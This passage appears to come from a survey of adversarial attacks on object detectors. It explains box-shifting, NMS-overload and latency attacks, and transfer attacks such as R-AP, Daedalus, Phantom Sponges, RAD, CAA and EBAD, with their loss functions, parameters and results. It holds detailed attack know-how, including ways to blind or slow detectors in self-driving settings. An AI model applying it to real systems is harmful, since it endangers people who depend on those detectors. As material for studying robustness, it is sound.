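Besides naming and scoring objects, a detector has to put each box in the right place and report each object only once. An attacker who disrupts either of these tasks can ruin the output even if every class name stays correct.

### How far a box has to move

If a perturbation shifts the predicted box for a 100 by 100 pixel dog 20 pixels sideways, its IoU with the true box is 0.67, so the detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

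If a box of width w moves sideways by d pixels, its IoU with its original position is (w − d) / (w + d). It fails at a threshold of 0.5 once it has moved more than a third of its width, and at 0.75 once it has moved more than a seventh. For an object 20 pixels wide, a shift of 3 pixels is enough to fail at 0.75.

COCO's usual mAP averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Suppose a detector found every object and nothing else, but placed every box too far to one side by a fifth of its width. Each box would have an IoU of 0.67, which passes four of the ten thresholds, so the detector would score 100 at a threshold of 0.5, 0 at 0.75 and 40 on the average. If the boxes also moved down by a fifth of their height, the IoU would be 0.47 and all of these scores would be 0.

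A small change in the raw output can move a box this far. On an anchor 128 pixels wide, adding 0.16 to the horizontal output is enough. TOG's untargeted attack alters the box coordinates, and *NumbOD* (2024) describes a newer attack that shifts and compresses the boxes as well as changing their classes.

### R-AP and the region proposal network

In a two-stage detector, an attacker can disrupt the boxes before the detector classifies them. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, introduced R-AP, which attacks only the region proposal network. The attacker changes the image to lower this loss:

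L = Σ zⱼ log sⱼ + Σ zⱼ [(Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)²]

Here sⱼ is the objectness score of proposal j, and the four Δ values are the offsets that move and resize its anchor. The switch zⱼ is 1 if the score is above 0.4 and the proposal's IoU with some annotated object is above 0.1. Otherwise it is 0, so the attack ignores proposals that are already useless.

The first sum lowers the scores of good proposals. The second pulls their offsets towards τ, which Li and colleagues set to 100,000. No box can reach offsets that large, so in practice this shifts every good proposal right and down and makes it wider and taller.

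Such a large τ also upsets the balance between the two sums. The slope of the second sum, the shape term, with respect to each offset starts at about −200,000, while the slope of the first with respect to a proposal's raw score is at most 0.6. Unless the implementation rescales them, the shape term determines almost the whole direction of the perturbation. Li and colleagues report results only for the two terms together, so the separate benefit of each is unknown.

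In each round, the attacker rescales the gradient to an L2 norm of 30, subtracts it from the image and clips the pixel values. The attack stops after 210 rounds, when no good proposals remain, or when the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls below 30 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of image quality, and 30 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Every run in the experiments used all 210 rounds and kept the PSNR above 30 decibels.

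The researchers tested R-AP on 3,000 COCO photographs. They computed one perturbation for each of five versions of Faster R-CNN, then added the five together and halved the sum. The mAP values below use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Clean | Perturbation for its own proposal network | Half the sum of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 59.2 | 5.1 | 37.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet | 47.1 | 11.0 | 26.4 |
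| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 31.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.5 | 16.8 | 37.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 64.8 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| R-FCN (not used in the attack) | 60.1 | not computed | 47.0 |

Random noise lowered mAP by less than one point. The results only partly support the idea behind R-AP that one attack on a shared component should damage every detector that has it. The perturbation for MobileNet reduced the VGG16 detector's mAP only from 59.2 to 56.8. These detectors share the design of the proposal network but not its weights.

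Most of the loss in mAP must have come from objects that the ResNet-101 detector missed altogether or boxes that it placed far from their objects. The detector kept 26 per cent of its mAP at a threshold of 0.5 and 21 per cent at 0.7, whereas slightly misplaced boxes would have lowered the score much more at 0.7 than at 0.5. The detector's second stage refines each proposal, which probably corrects the smaller errors.

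YOLOv3, SSD and DETR have no region proposal network, so an attacker can't compute this loss on them. The same is true of two-stage detectors that take their proposals from Selective Search, a conventional algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues mention as an alternative. A perturbation computed on another detector may still affect any of these detectors.

### Daedalus: boxes too small to overlap

NMS deletes a box only if it overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same class. In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) exploited this rule by shrinking the boxes. Suppose a detector places two 100 by 100 pixel boxes on a dog, with centres 20 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes the lower-scoring box. If a perturbation shrinks both boxes to 18 by 18 without moving their centres, they are two pixels apart and NMS keeps both.

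Neither box is a correct detection any more. An 18 by 18 box inside the dog's 100 by 100 box has an IoU of only 0.03 with it, so the detector has produced two false positives and missed the dog. Shrinking the boxes to 59 by 59 pixels would be enough to avoid deletion, because their IoU with each other would then be just below 0.5.

The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted loss f, which is an average over all boxes whose predicted class is one that the attacker has chosen:

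f = mean of [(oᵢpᵢ − 1)² + (wᵢhᵢ / WH)²]

Here oᵢ is the objectness score, pᵢ the highest class probability, wᵢ and hᵢ the width and height of the box, and W and H those of the image. The first term raises each box's confidence towards 1, so that the box passes the detector's confidence threshold. The second term shrinks the box.

YOLOv3 predicts the logarithms of a box's width and height relative to its anchor, so the slope of the second term with respect to either output is 2(wᵢhᵢ / WH)². This slope is about 950 times smaller for an 18 by 18 box than for a 100 by 100 box. The attack therefore works mostly on large boxes, which are also the most likely to overlap their neighbours.

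Wang and colleagues also tried minimising the IoU of every pair of boxes directly. This is slow because YOLOv3's 10,647 boxes form about 57 million pairs. On ten COCO images, it took 2,376 seconds per image, compared with 1,337 for the size-only loss. The size-only loss also succeeded more often. When success meant reducing the loss by half, the size-only version succeeded on all ten images and the pairwise version on four. A third version, which shrank the boxes and also spread out their centres, was between the two in speed and did no better than the size-only loss at any setting.

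The main tests used YOLOv3 on samples of 10 and 100 COCO images. The detector reported 812 boxes on 100 clean images and 286,469, or almost 2,900 per image, on the attacked versions. False positives made up at least 90 per cent of the boxes in the weakest attacks and up to 99.9 per cent in the strongest. The mAP fell from between 45 and 59, depending on the settings, to 17.8 or less, and reached 0 once the attack reduced its loss by more than a fifth.

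The samples are small, but the effect is too large to be due to chance. The visibility of the changes is less certain. The distortion values that Wang and colleagues list are too high to be L2 norms for a 416 by 416 image with values from 0 to 1, so they are probably squared norms. If so, the typical change was about 3.5 on the 0 to 255 scale when the loss had to fall by 30 per cent, and about 42 when it had to fall by 90 per cent. A change of 3.5 may well go unnoticed, while a change of 42 would be visible, but an attacker has little reason to make such a large change when smaller ones already reduce mAP to 0.

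Changing the duplicate-removal rule to Soft-NMS didn't help. Soft-NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, but boxes that don't overlap keep their scores. Nearly all attacks on Soft-NMS produced a false positive rate of 100 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also discarded every box below about 4,200 square pixels, roughly 65 by 65, which barely changed the results. One likely reason is that boxes can survive duplicate removal if they are small enough relative to the distance between them. Neighbouring positions on YOLOv3's coarsest grid are 32 pixels apart, so boxes centred there can be up to 96 pixels wide before their IoU exceeds 0.5. A size limit that removed these boxes would also remove the boxes around many real objects.

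DETR and Deformable-DETR have no NMS step for Daedalus to break, and DETR can't output thousands of boxes because it has only 100 output slots. DETA uses NMS, so it lacks this protection. The AFOG results of Yahn and colleagues show that omitting NMS doesn't make a detector robust in general.

### Phantom Sponges: slowing the detector down

Thousands of surviving boxes also take time to process. The attack in *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) aims to cause this delay. Its perturbation is universal, so the attacker computes it once and adds it unchanged to every image, including every frame of a video.

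YOLO's network does the same number of calculations for every image of a given size, so a perturbation can't easily slow it down. The time that NMS needs, however, depends on how many candidate boxes pass the confidence threshold. The attack lowers a weighted sum of three terms:

L = λ₁ · L_more + λ₂ · L_area + λ₃ · L_keep

- L_more adds up T − oᵢpᵢ over the candidates that fail the confidence threshold T, then divides by the total number of candidates. Here pᵢ is the probability of one chosen class, such as "car". With T = 0.25, a candidate with an objectness of 0.1 and a car probability of 0.5 adds 0.20 to the sum. Once it passes the threshold, it adds nothing, and the attack can concentrate on the rest.
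- L_area is the average area of the candidates that pass. Smaller boxes overlap less, so NMS deletes fewer of them in each round.
- L_keep takes each box that the detector reports on the clean image, finds the best-overlapping box in the attacked output, and averages 1 − IoU. This preserves the original detections, so that the attack may go unnoticed for longer.

If none of n boxes overlap, NMS makes (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 80 boxes that is 3,160, and for 9,000 boxes it is about 40 million. This growth is quadratic in the procedure Shapira and colleagues describe, although they call it factorial. The measured times rise more slowly than the number of comparisons, probably because the hardware makes many comparisons in parallel.

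The researchers trained each perturbation on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others, using a small version of YOLOv5. The milder setting has λ₁ = 0.6, λ₃ = 0.4 and an L2 budget of 30. For the stronger one, they used λ₁ = 1 and a budget of 70, and did not try to keep the original detections.

| Images | Setting | Candidates reaching NMS | NMS time (ms) | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
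| Berkeley driving scenes | Clean | 80 | 2.2 | 100% |
| Berkeley driving scenes | Milder | 9,000 | 13 | 77% |
| Berkeley driving scenes | Stronger | 19,200 | 37.1 | 18% |
| PASCAL VOC | Clean | 50 | 2.2 | 100% |
| PASCAL VOC | Milder | 3,000 | 5.4 | 72% |
| PASCAL VOC | Stronger | 18,200 | 32.6 | 3.7% |

The milder attack does better on driving scenes than on PASCAL VOC photographs because objects in driving scenes appear in more predictable places. The perturbation can fill the other parts of the picture, such as the sides of the frame, with false cars.

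In a test on 15 driving videos, the stronger setting raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds and cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 per second. (The paper gives this as a 251 per cent increase, but taking 2.5 times as long is an increase of about 150 per cent.) On the Berkeley scenes, this setting lost 82 per cent of the original detections. The setting that kept 77 per cent of them increased the total time by 45 per cent, which would leave about 28 frames per second. An attacker therefore has to choose between a large slowdown and one that is hard to notice.

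The slowdown did not carry over to other versions of YOLO. The stronger perturbation for YOLOv5 left only 10 candidates on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, and NMS took no longer than usual. It still hid most of the objects, as YOLOv3 kept 10 per cent of its original detections and YOLOv4 5 per cent. When Shapira and colleagues trained one perturbation on all three versions, at least 11,800 candidates reached NMS on each.

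An attack can also slow a detector down, increasing its inference latency, which is a separate outcome from a wrong detection. Nguyen and colleagues class slowdown as an attack on a system's availability, and Winter and colleagues describe it as uncommon and usually an additional effect. It matters most where a late answer is as harmful as a wrong one. *Overload Latency Attacks on Object Detection for Edge Devices* (2024), a later paper on the same weakness, gives self-driving cars and unmanned shops as examples.

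An operator can bound the delay by limiting the number of candidates or the processing time, but the detector may then discard real objects or skip frames. DETR avoids the problem because it has no NMS step to overload.

### ShiftAttack: keeping the wrong duplicate

An attacker can also misplace a detection without moving any box. NMS keeps the highest-scoring duplicate, which isn't necessarily the best placed. ShiftAttack, which Winter and colleagues describe as only shifting the predicted boxes, makes poorly placed boxes score higher than well-placed ones.

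Suppose a detector has two candidates for the 100 by 100 dog. The first is 5 pixels too far right and scores 0.92. The second is 30 pixels too far right and scores 0.70. Their IoU with each other is 0.60, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first and deletes the second. If a perturbation lowers the first score to 0.72 and raises the second to 0.78, NMS keeps the second and deletes the first. The detector still reports one dog with high confidence, but the IoU with the annotated box has fallen from 0.90 to 0.54.

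This swap alone can do only limited damage, because NMS removes the better box only if the promoted box overlaps it by more than the NMS threshold. If the better box fits the object exactly and the NMS threshold is 0.5, the promoted box must have an IoU above 0.5 with the object. It still counts as correct at an evaluation threshold of 0.5 and fails only at stricter ones. To do more damage, the attacker also has to lower the better box's score below the confidence threshold.

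The same thing can happen by accident. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) points out that an attack meant to hide a person may lower the scores of well-placed boxes but let a worse-placed box of moderate confidence appear in the output. It adds IoU to the loss so that the attack lowers both the score and the overlap.

ShiftAttack needs NMS to choose among ranked duplicates. NMS does this for nearly every object in YOLO and Faster R-CNN, but DETR does not use NMS, so the attack cannot work there. An attacker can still try to change the coordinates that DETR predicts in the slot for the dog.

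### The Butterfly Effect attack: changes far from the object

The pixels that move a box don't have to lie inside it. Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, searched for small changes in one part of an image that alter detections in another. The search uses a genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, and needs only the detector's predictions, with no gradients. It scores each perturbation on three objectives:

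- The L2 norm of the perturbation, which should be small.
- The overlap with the original detections, which should also be small. For each original box, the algorithm finds the new box of the same class with the highest IoU, then averages these values. If three cars have best IoUs of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the result is 0.6.
- The distance between the changed pixels and the detected objects, weighted by the strength of the change, which should be large.

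The algorithm scores the three goals separately because they conflict. It ranks a perturbation highest if no other is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Ties go to the perturbations that differ most from the rest. It then swaps pixel values between good candidates, makes random changes to at most 1 per cent of the pixels at a time, and repeats. With 101 candidates and 100 rounds, this takes about 10,000 runs of the detector per image.

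Doan and colleagues trained 25 YOLOv5 models and 25 DETR models from different random starting points and tested them on 16 street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. They perturbed only the right half of each image. In the left half, the pixels stayed the same, but detected boxes changed size, some objects were no longer detected and false ones appeared. The perturbation sometimes corrected a mistake.

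DETR was more sensitive than YOLOv5. In one scene, a very small change on the right shrank DETR's box around a car on the left, while YOLOv5 showed no obvious change on the left even under clearly visible noise. Doan and colleagues suggest that attention is responsible, because it lets any two regions of the image affect each other directly. Training 25 models of each type makes it unlikely that one unusual model caused the difference. But DETR and YOLOv5 differ in many ways besides attention, and the comparison used only 16 images.

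The overlap score is also hard to interpret. Doan and colleagues report values of around 0.6 for some perturbations, but they average over every original box, including those in the half of the image that they changed. The score therefore doesn't isolate the effect on the unchanged half, and the main evidence for that effect is a handful of example images. The score also leaves out false objects, since it measures only what happened to the original boxes.

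*Attack Anything* (2024) uses gradients to change the background so that objects are hidden from the detector. Its loss includes a term that multiplies each box's confidence by the sum of its width and height. The attack can lower this term by shrinking a box or reducing its confidence.

Removing NMS or the proposal network gives no protection against this attack, because the search treats the detector as a black box. A convolutional detector would be immune only if the changed pixels lay outside its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a given output. YOLOv5's receptive field is large enough for the attack to work at least sometimes. In the paper's opening example, noise in the left part of a street scene made YOLOv5 miss bicycles on the right.

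## Perturbations for images and detectors not seen in advance

DAG and TOG compute a new perturbation for each image, and it usually loses much of its effect on other detectors. A perturbation can work on new images without working on new detectors, and vice versa. For example, the universal perturbation of Shapira and colleagues slowed YOLOv5 on new images but did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. Other attacks need a new perturbation for each image but can disrupt detectors that the attacker has never run.

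### One perturbation for many images

Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS) looks for a single perturbation v that hides the objects in a whole set of images. The attacker goes through the images one at a time and corrects v a little at each. For image xᵢ, the correction vᵢ is the array that minimises

Σ p(r) + ‖v + vᵢ‖

The sum covers every box r that the detector still reports on xᵢ + v + vᵢ, and p(r) is the highest class probability of that box. The norm, here the average absolute change per pixel, keeps the perturbation small. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021) uses this version of the loss, dropping a term that raised the probability of "background" because not every detector outputs that probability.

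1. Set vᵢ to zero and lower the loss by gradient descent on vᵢ.
2. Add vᵢ to v.
3. Bring any entry of v that exceeds a fixed limit back to that limit.
4. Go on to the next image, and start again after the last one.

Suppose the limit is 10 and v is (3, −6) at two pixel values. If the next image needs a correction of (2, −5), v becomes (5, −10), because −11 would exceed the limit. A correction for one image can partly undo the correction for an earlier one, so the attacker needs many passes, which Teli and Oh set to 250.

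They attacked a Faster R-CNN with separate perturbations for people, cars, trucks, traffic lights and stop signs. They measured success by the "blind degree", which is lower when the attack is stronger. The image-level value is the share of images that still have at least one detection with confidence above 0.7, and the instance-level value is the average number of such detections per image. If three images keep 4, 0 and 2 such detections, the two values are 0.67 and 2.

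Perturbations too small for people to notice made the detector miss every category except people in most images. As the limit rose, stop signs were the least resistant category, followed by trucks, traffic lights and cars. But the images came from the COCO training set, which the detector was also trained on, and Teli and Oh describe no separate test images. Their experiment shows that one perturbation can work on many known images. Shapira and colleagues' results on held-out images are better evidence that a universal perturbation also works on new ones.

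*G-UAP* (2019) applies the same idea to the region proposal network, making it mistake objects for background. The attacker doesn't have to choose a wrong label for each proposal, as DAG requires, or know how many objects an image contains. This suits a universal perturbation, because proposals differ between images. Like R-AP, however, the method needs a detector with a proposal network.

Once an attacker has a universal perturbation, they can attack another image just by adding it to that image. However, Winter and colleagues describe universal attacks as generally less effective than image-specific ones. One likely reason is that a fixed pattern can't concentrate its changes on a dog that appears in a different place in each photograph.

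### UEA: a network that outputs perturbations

An attacker can also train a network to produce a different perturbation for each image. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, call their version Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA). A generator network takes a clean image and outputs the attacked one in a single pass. The costly optimisation takes place beforehand, while the generator learns to lower this loss:

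L = L_GAN + 0.05 · L_dist + L_class + Σ cₘ ‖Aₘ ⊙ (Xₘ − Rₘ)‖₂

- L_GAN involves a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell attacked images from clean ones. The generator lowers this term by producing images that the discriminator takes for clean.
- L_dist is the L2 distance between the clean and attacked images.
- L_class is the loss from DAG, applied to proposals that score at least 0.7.
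- The last term, the feature loss, acts on the backbone, the part of a detector that turns pixels into features. Xₘ is the feature map at layer m, Rₘ is a random map that stays fixed throughout training, and the attack pulls Xₘ towards it. Wei and colleagues used two layers, with weights cₘ of 0.0001 and 0.0002.

The array Aₘ gives features on objects more weight than those in the background. For each pixel, the attacker adds up the scores of all proposals that cover it and divides by the total number of proposals, which is 300. Suppose 120 proposals with an average score of 0.9 cover a pixel on the dog, while 10 proposals with an average score of 0.3 cover a pixel in the sky. Their weights are 0.36 and 0.01, so a change to the dog's features counts 36 times as much as the same change to the sky's.

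Wei and colleagues trained the generator against Faster R-CNN on 5,011 PASCAL VOC images and tested it on 4,952 others. They then tested the same attacked images on SSD300, a one-stage detector they had not used to train the generator.

| Images | Faster R-CNN mAP | SSD300 mAP | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70 | 68 | – |
| DAG | 5 | 64 | 9.3 |
| UEA | 5 | 20 | 0.01 |

On Faster R-CNN, UEA's generator matched DAG's image-by-image optimisation and was about 930 times faster, not counting its training. The comparison doesn't control for how visible the changes are, though, because UEA penalises large changes through L_dist but sets no fixed ε, and DAG's changes grow with the number of rounds an image needs.

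Most of UEA's effect on SSD300 comes from the feature loss. When Wei and colleagues trained the generator without it, the attack still worked on Faster R-CNN but did limited damage to SSD300. Transferring the attack to SSD300 is fairly easy because both detectors use VGG16 as their backbone. Wei and colleagues expect UEA to work on many other detectors because most have a feature network, but this experiment didn't include any with a different backbone.

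### What an attacker needs from the victim

Attacks on an unseen detector, the victim, differ in what they require from it.

| Attack | Surrogates | Information from the victim | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | One, with full access | None | 0 |
| OSFD | One, with full access | None | 0 |
| CAA | One or more, with full access | Final boxes and class names | Up to 6 |
| EBAD | Several, with full access | The value of its loss | 5 in the main tests |
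| PRFA | None | Final detections | One per trial change |

### RAD: suppressing the relevance map

A relevance map is a heat map that shows how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. In *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) observed that different detectors have similar maps for the same image. For a photograph of a stop sign, for example, the maps of three detectors highlight much the same parts. Their attack, RAD, lowers the values in the surrogate's map instead of lowering the surrogate's scores directly.

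1. Run the surrogate on the current image and select 20 outputs with high confidence.
2. Give every class output a starting relevance. A selected output with probability y gets y(1 − y), and any other output gets −y times the mean probability of the selected ones. With a mean of 0.8, an unselected output of 0.1 starts at −0.08.
3. Pass the relevance back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.
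4. Compute the gradient of the resulting map with respect to the image. Repeat this for copies of the image with all pixel values divided by 2, 4 and so on, and average the gradients.
5. Divide the averaged gradient by its mean absolute value, multiply by a step size of 2 and subtract the result from the image. Clip the total change to ε.

In step 3, each unit shares its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose a unit with relevance 0.6 receives input from two others, with activations of 2 and 1 and positive weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Their contributions are 0.8 and 0.2, so they get 0.48 and 0.12 of the relevance. (A slightly different rule applies to units that can have negative values.)

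As in DAG, pixel values with larger gradients change more. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing outputs for box size instead of class. On RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, that version reduced mAP from 38.1 to 31.9, while the class version reduced it to 19.9.

The main test used YOLOv3 as the surrogate, 5,000 COCO validation images, ten steps and an ε of 16. The mAP values are probably averages over COCO's range of IoU thresholds.

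| Detector | Clean | Random noise | DAG | RAD without averaging | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 33.4 | 31.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 18.1 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 19.1 |
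| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 22.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 35.0 |

In the paper's results, mAP fell by only 35 per cent for EfficientDet and by just under half for Hybrid Task Cascade, contrary to the abstract's claim that it more than halved for all eight victim detectors.

Random noise in the resized images had already lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 9.1 points, so the adversarial pattern doesn't account for the whole drop. The pattern still matters a great deal, because RAD did much more damage than the noise with a smaller typical change (a root mean square of 6.5, compared with 9 for the noise).

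Despite RAD's name, the relevance map also accounts for only part of its success. On Faster R-CNN, RAD without gradient averaging beats DAG by 2.9 points, and averaging adds another 3.5 points. Averaging makes the perturbation less dependent on the surrogate's response to one exact set of pixel values. Chen and colleagues also used RAD to produce AOCO, a published set of perturbed COCO images.

### CAA: changing the objects around the victim object

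*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) builds on the idea that a detector's decision about one object depends partly on the others in the scene. Its context-aware attack (CAA) aims to make the detector mislabel an object, and also changes the surrounding objects to fit the false label.

The attacker first uses a large set of photographs to estimate how often each pair of classes appears together, how far apart the objects usually are, and how large they are. In the paper's example, a photograph contains two birds, and the attacker wants the detector to label one of them as a table. The probability of a chair given a table is 0.46.

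1. Compute a perturbation that turns only the first bird into a table. Apply it and check what the victim detects.
2. If the victim doesn't report a table, compute a new perturbation that also turns the second bird into a chair.
3. If that fails too, add a false chair next to the table, with the average distance and size from the photographs.

The attacker stops as soon as the attack succeeds, and makes at most six queries. The victim's answers serve only to decide when to stop, so final boxes and class names are enough. Each perturbation comes from a mislabelling attack like TOG's, with a joint loss over N surrogates:

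L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_N L_N

Lᵢ is the loss of surrogate i for the false list of objects. The weights αᵢ are positive and sum to 1. A perturbation that lowers all of these losses can't depend on a peculiarity of one detector.

Cai, Xie and colleagues tested perturbation budgets of 10, 20 and 30 on images from PASCAL VOC and COCO. On unseen detectors, attack plans that used context raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points on average over attacks that ignored it. The experiments also include a control that gives the other objects random labels, because more attempts give the attacker more chances to succeed whatever the labels.

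*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) describes an attack that needs no trial and error. The attacker chooses a plan using only counts of how often objects appear together, then sends the detector only the finished image. The target detector also checks for combinations of objects that don't normally appear together, so a consistent scene matters even more.

### EBAD: reweighting the surrogates

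One surrogate can dominate a joint loss. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) found in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* that YOLOv3's loss for a false target was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. If the gradients differ by a similar factor, the sign of their sum is almost always the sign of YOLOv3's gradient, and Faster R-CNN has little effect on the perturbation. With equal weights and a budget of 10, the attack succeeded on YOLOv3 in 91.5 per cent of images and on Faster R-CNN in 27.9 per cent, although both were surrogates.

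Their attack, EBAD, therefore begins by balancing the weights for each image:

αᵢ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

If two surrogates have losses of 6 and 2, their weights are 8 / 12 = 0.67 and 8 / 4 = 2. Each surrogate then contributes 4 to the joint loss.

The attacker next adjusts the weights to suit the victim. Suppose the perturbation computed with weights (0.67, 2) gives the victim a loss of 3.1 for the attacker's target, and the step size for the weights is 0.2.

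1. Raise the first weight to 0.87, compute a new perturbation and query the victim. Its loss is 3.4.
2. Lower the first weight to 0.47, compute another perturbation and query again. The loss is 2.6.
3. Keep 0.47, because it gives the lowest loss, and do the same with the second weight.

With two surrogates, the attacker uses five queries to test the initial image and then try raising and lowering each weight once. The attacker stops early if the victim model outputs the target label.

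Cai, Tan and Asif call EBAD a black-box attack, but it needs the victim detector's loss, not just its detections. A detector's training loss normally also depends on candidates that are discarded before the final output, so the detections alone may not be enough to calculate it. For this reason, Winter and colleagues classify EBAD as grey-box.

The main experiment used 500 PASCAL VOC images with two to six objects each. An attack succeeded if the victim reported the chosen false label in a box whose IoU with the original object was above 0.3. These are the success rates in per cent at a budget of 10, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as the surrogates.

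| Victim | Equal weights | Balanced, no queries | Reweighted only | Balanced and reweighted | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 11.6 | 30.9 | 24.3 | 53.2 | 22.6 |
| Libra R-CNN | 9.2 | 33.4 | 28.0 | 56.6 | 20.4 |
| FoveaBox | 9.0 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 47.2 | 33.6 |
| FreeAnchor | 13.4 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 57.4 | 39.2 |
| DETR | 5.6 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 20.2 |

Balancing uses no information from the victim model and roughly doubles or triples the success rate. On RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN, balancing alone beats CAA, even though CAA had five attempts. This comparison may not be entirely even, because the two attacks apply ε differently. Queries help most when combined with balancing. When Cai, Tan and Asif raised the budget to 30, the full attack succeeded on 58.8 per cent of images against DETR and on 76.8 to 83.0 per cent against the other victims.

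These percentages look modest next to the mAP losses under RAD, but CAA and EBAD attackers have a harder task. They need the detector to output a particular wrong label in a particular place, whereas any error counts as success for RAD.

### OSFD: distorting features under augmentation

Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD) attacks the surrogate's internal features. Winter and colleagues write that its loss suppresses the strong features on objects and amplifies those around them, and that its data augmentation changes the image while the attacker computes the perturbation.

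1. Apply the augmentation to the current attacked image.
2. Run the surrogate and read its internal feature maps.
3. Change the pixels so that features on the objects become weaker and features next to them become stronger.
4. Repeat with the updated image.

Suppose the feature values in one row are 0.2, 3.0, 3.2 and 0.3, with the dog in the middle two positions. After the attack, they might be 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, so the dog no longer stands out. The later parts of any detector that receives similar features then have little information for finding or classifying objects, whether they use anchors, proposals or output slots. The detector can miss objects, report ones that aren't there or assign wrong labels.

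Augmentation serves a similar purpose to RAD's averaged gradients. Because it varies the image, the attack tends to favour pixel changes that work across versions over those that work on only one.

The original tests of OSFD used a sample of 2,000 PASCAL VOC 2012 images and included detectors from the YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR families. The attack usually sets ε to 5 and k, which controls how strongly it amplifies features, to 3. In tests by Winter and colleagues, OSFD took 44 seconds per image, so achieving transfer this way takes far longer than a single pass through UEA's generator.

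### PRFA: searching with returned detections

Like the Butterfly Effect attack, the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA) searches using only the detections that the victim returns. It uses no surrogate or gradients. In this kind of search, the attacker changes part of the image, queries the victim, keeps the change if the detections get worse, and tries again.

PRFA limits the search to hard-to-see patches at critical points around the objects, which leaves far fewer possibilities than searching the whole image would. According to Winter and colleagues, this placement also prevents the detector from finding a slightly worse box next to the one the attack removed.

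A search doesn't require the surrogate to resemble the victim, but it needs many queries. Cai, Xie and colleagues say query-based attacks usually need hundreds or thousands. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attack on detectors that needed more than 30,000, a number the detector's owner could easily notice.

### Why perturbations transfer

Detectors with different output stages can still extract similar features from an image. Many start from a backbone pretrained to classify photographs and are then trained on the same detection datasets. A pattern that erases the features of a dog in one network may therefore do so in another. In one example, Chen and colleagues computed a perturbation on Mask R-CNN for a photograph of a desk. Given the perturbed image, five other detectors all missed the laptop, keyboard and mouse, and four of them reported a bed that wasn't there. Unrelated detectors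 would be unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

This also explains why attackers have used image classifiers as surrogates. *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* applies universal perturbations computed against classifiers such as VGG16 to one-stage and two-stage detectors. However, ordinary PGD on a classifier transfers poorly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP only to 35.4, a smaller drop than random noise caused.

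How well a perturbation transfers to another detector seems to depend more on the backbone than on the output stage. When Winter and colleagues computed OSFD perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, DETR lost 93 per cent of its mAP and FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors, lost 97 per cent. Both also use ResNet-50, but their output stages have little in common with Faster R-CNN's. Detectors with other backbones lost 78 per cent or less. The earlier R-AP results fit this pattern, since a perturbation for a Faster R-CNN with one backbone barely affected a Faster R-CNN with a different one.

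Perturbations can also transfer between detectors with different backbones. OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3, which shared its backbone with none of the other detectors, removed at least 84 per cent of the mAP of every detector except DINO.

### Why they often fail to

Advanced attacks on detectors often work poorly on kinds of detector they weren't designed for. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) attributes this partly to attacks targeting components that other detectors lack. DAG's class loss, for example, depends on Faster R-CNN's proposals, which SSD300 lacks. In Wei and colleagues' test, DAG lowered SSD300's score by only four points.

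Differences in weights and code also weaken transfer. TOG lost most of its effect between two implementations of YOLOv3. Differences in training data could have a similar effect, but there is little published evidence either way. EBAD's surrogates and victims and Winter and colleagues' detectors were all trained on COCO and came from the same software library. A detector that a company trains on its own photographs may be harder to attack than these results suggest.

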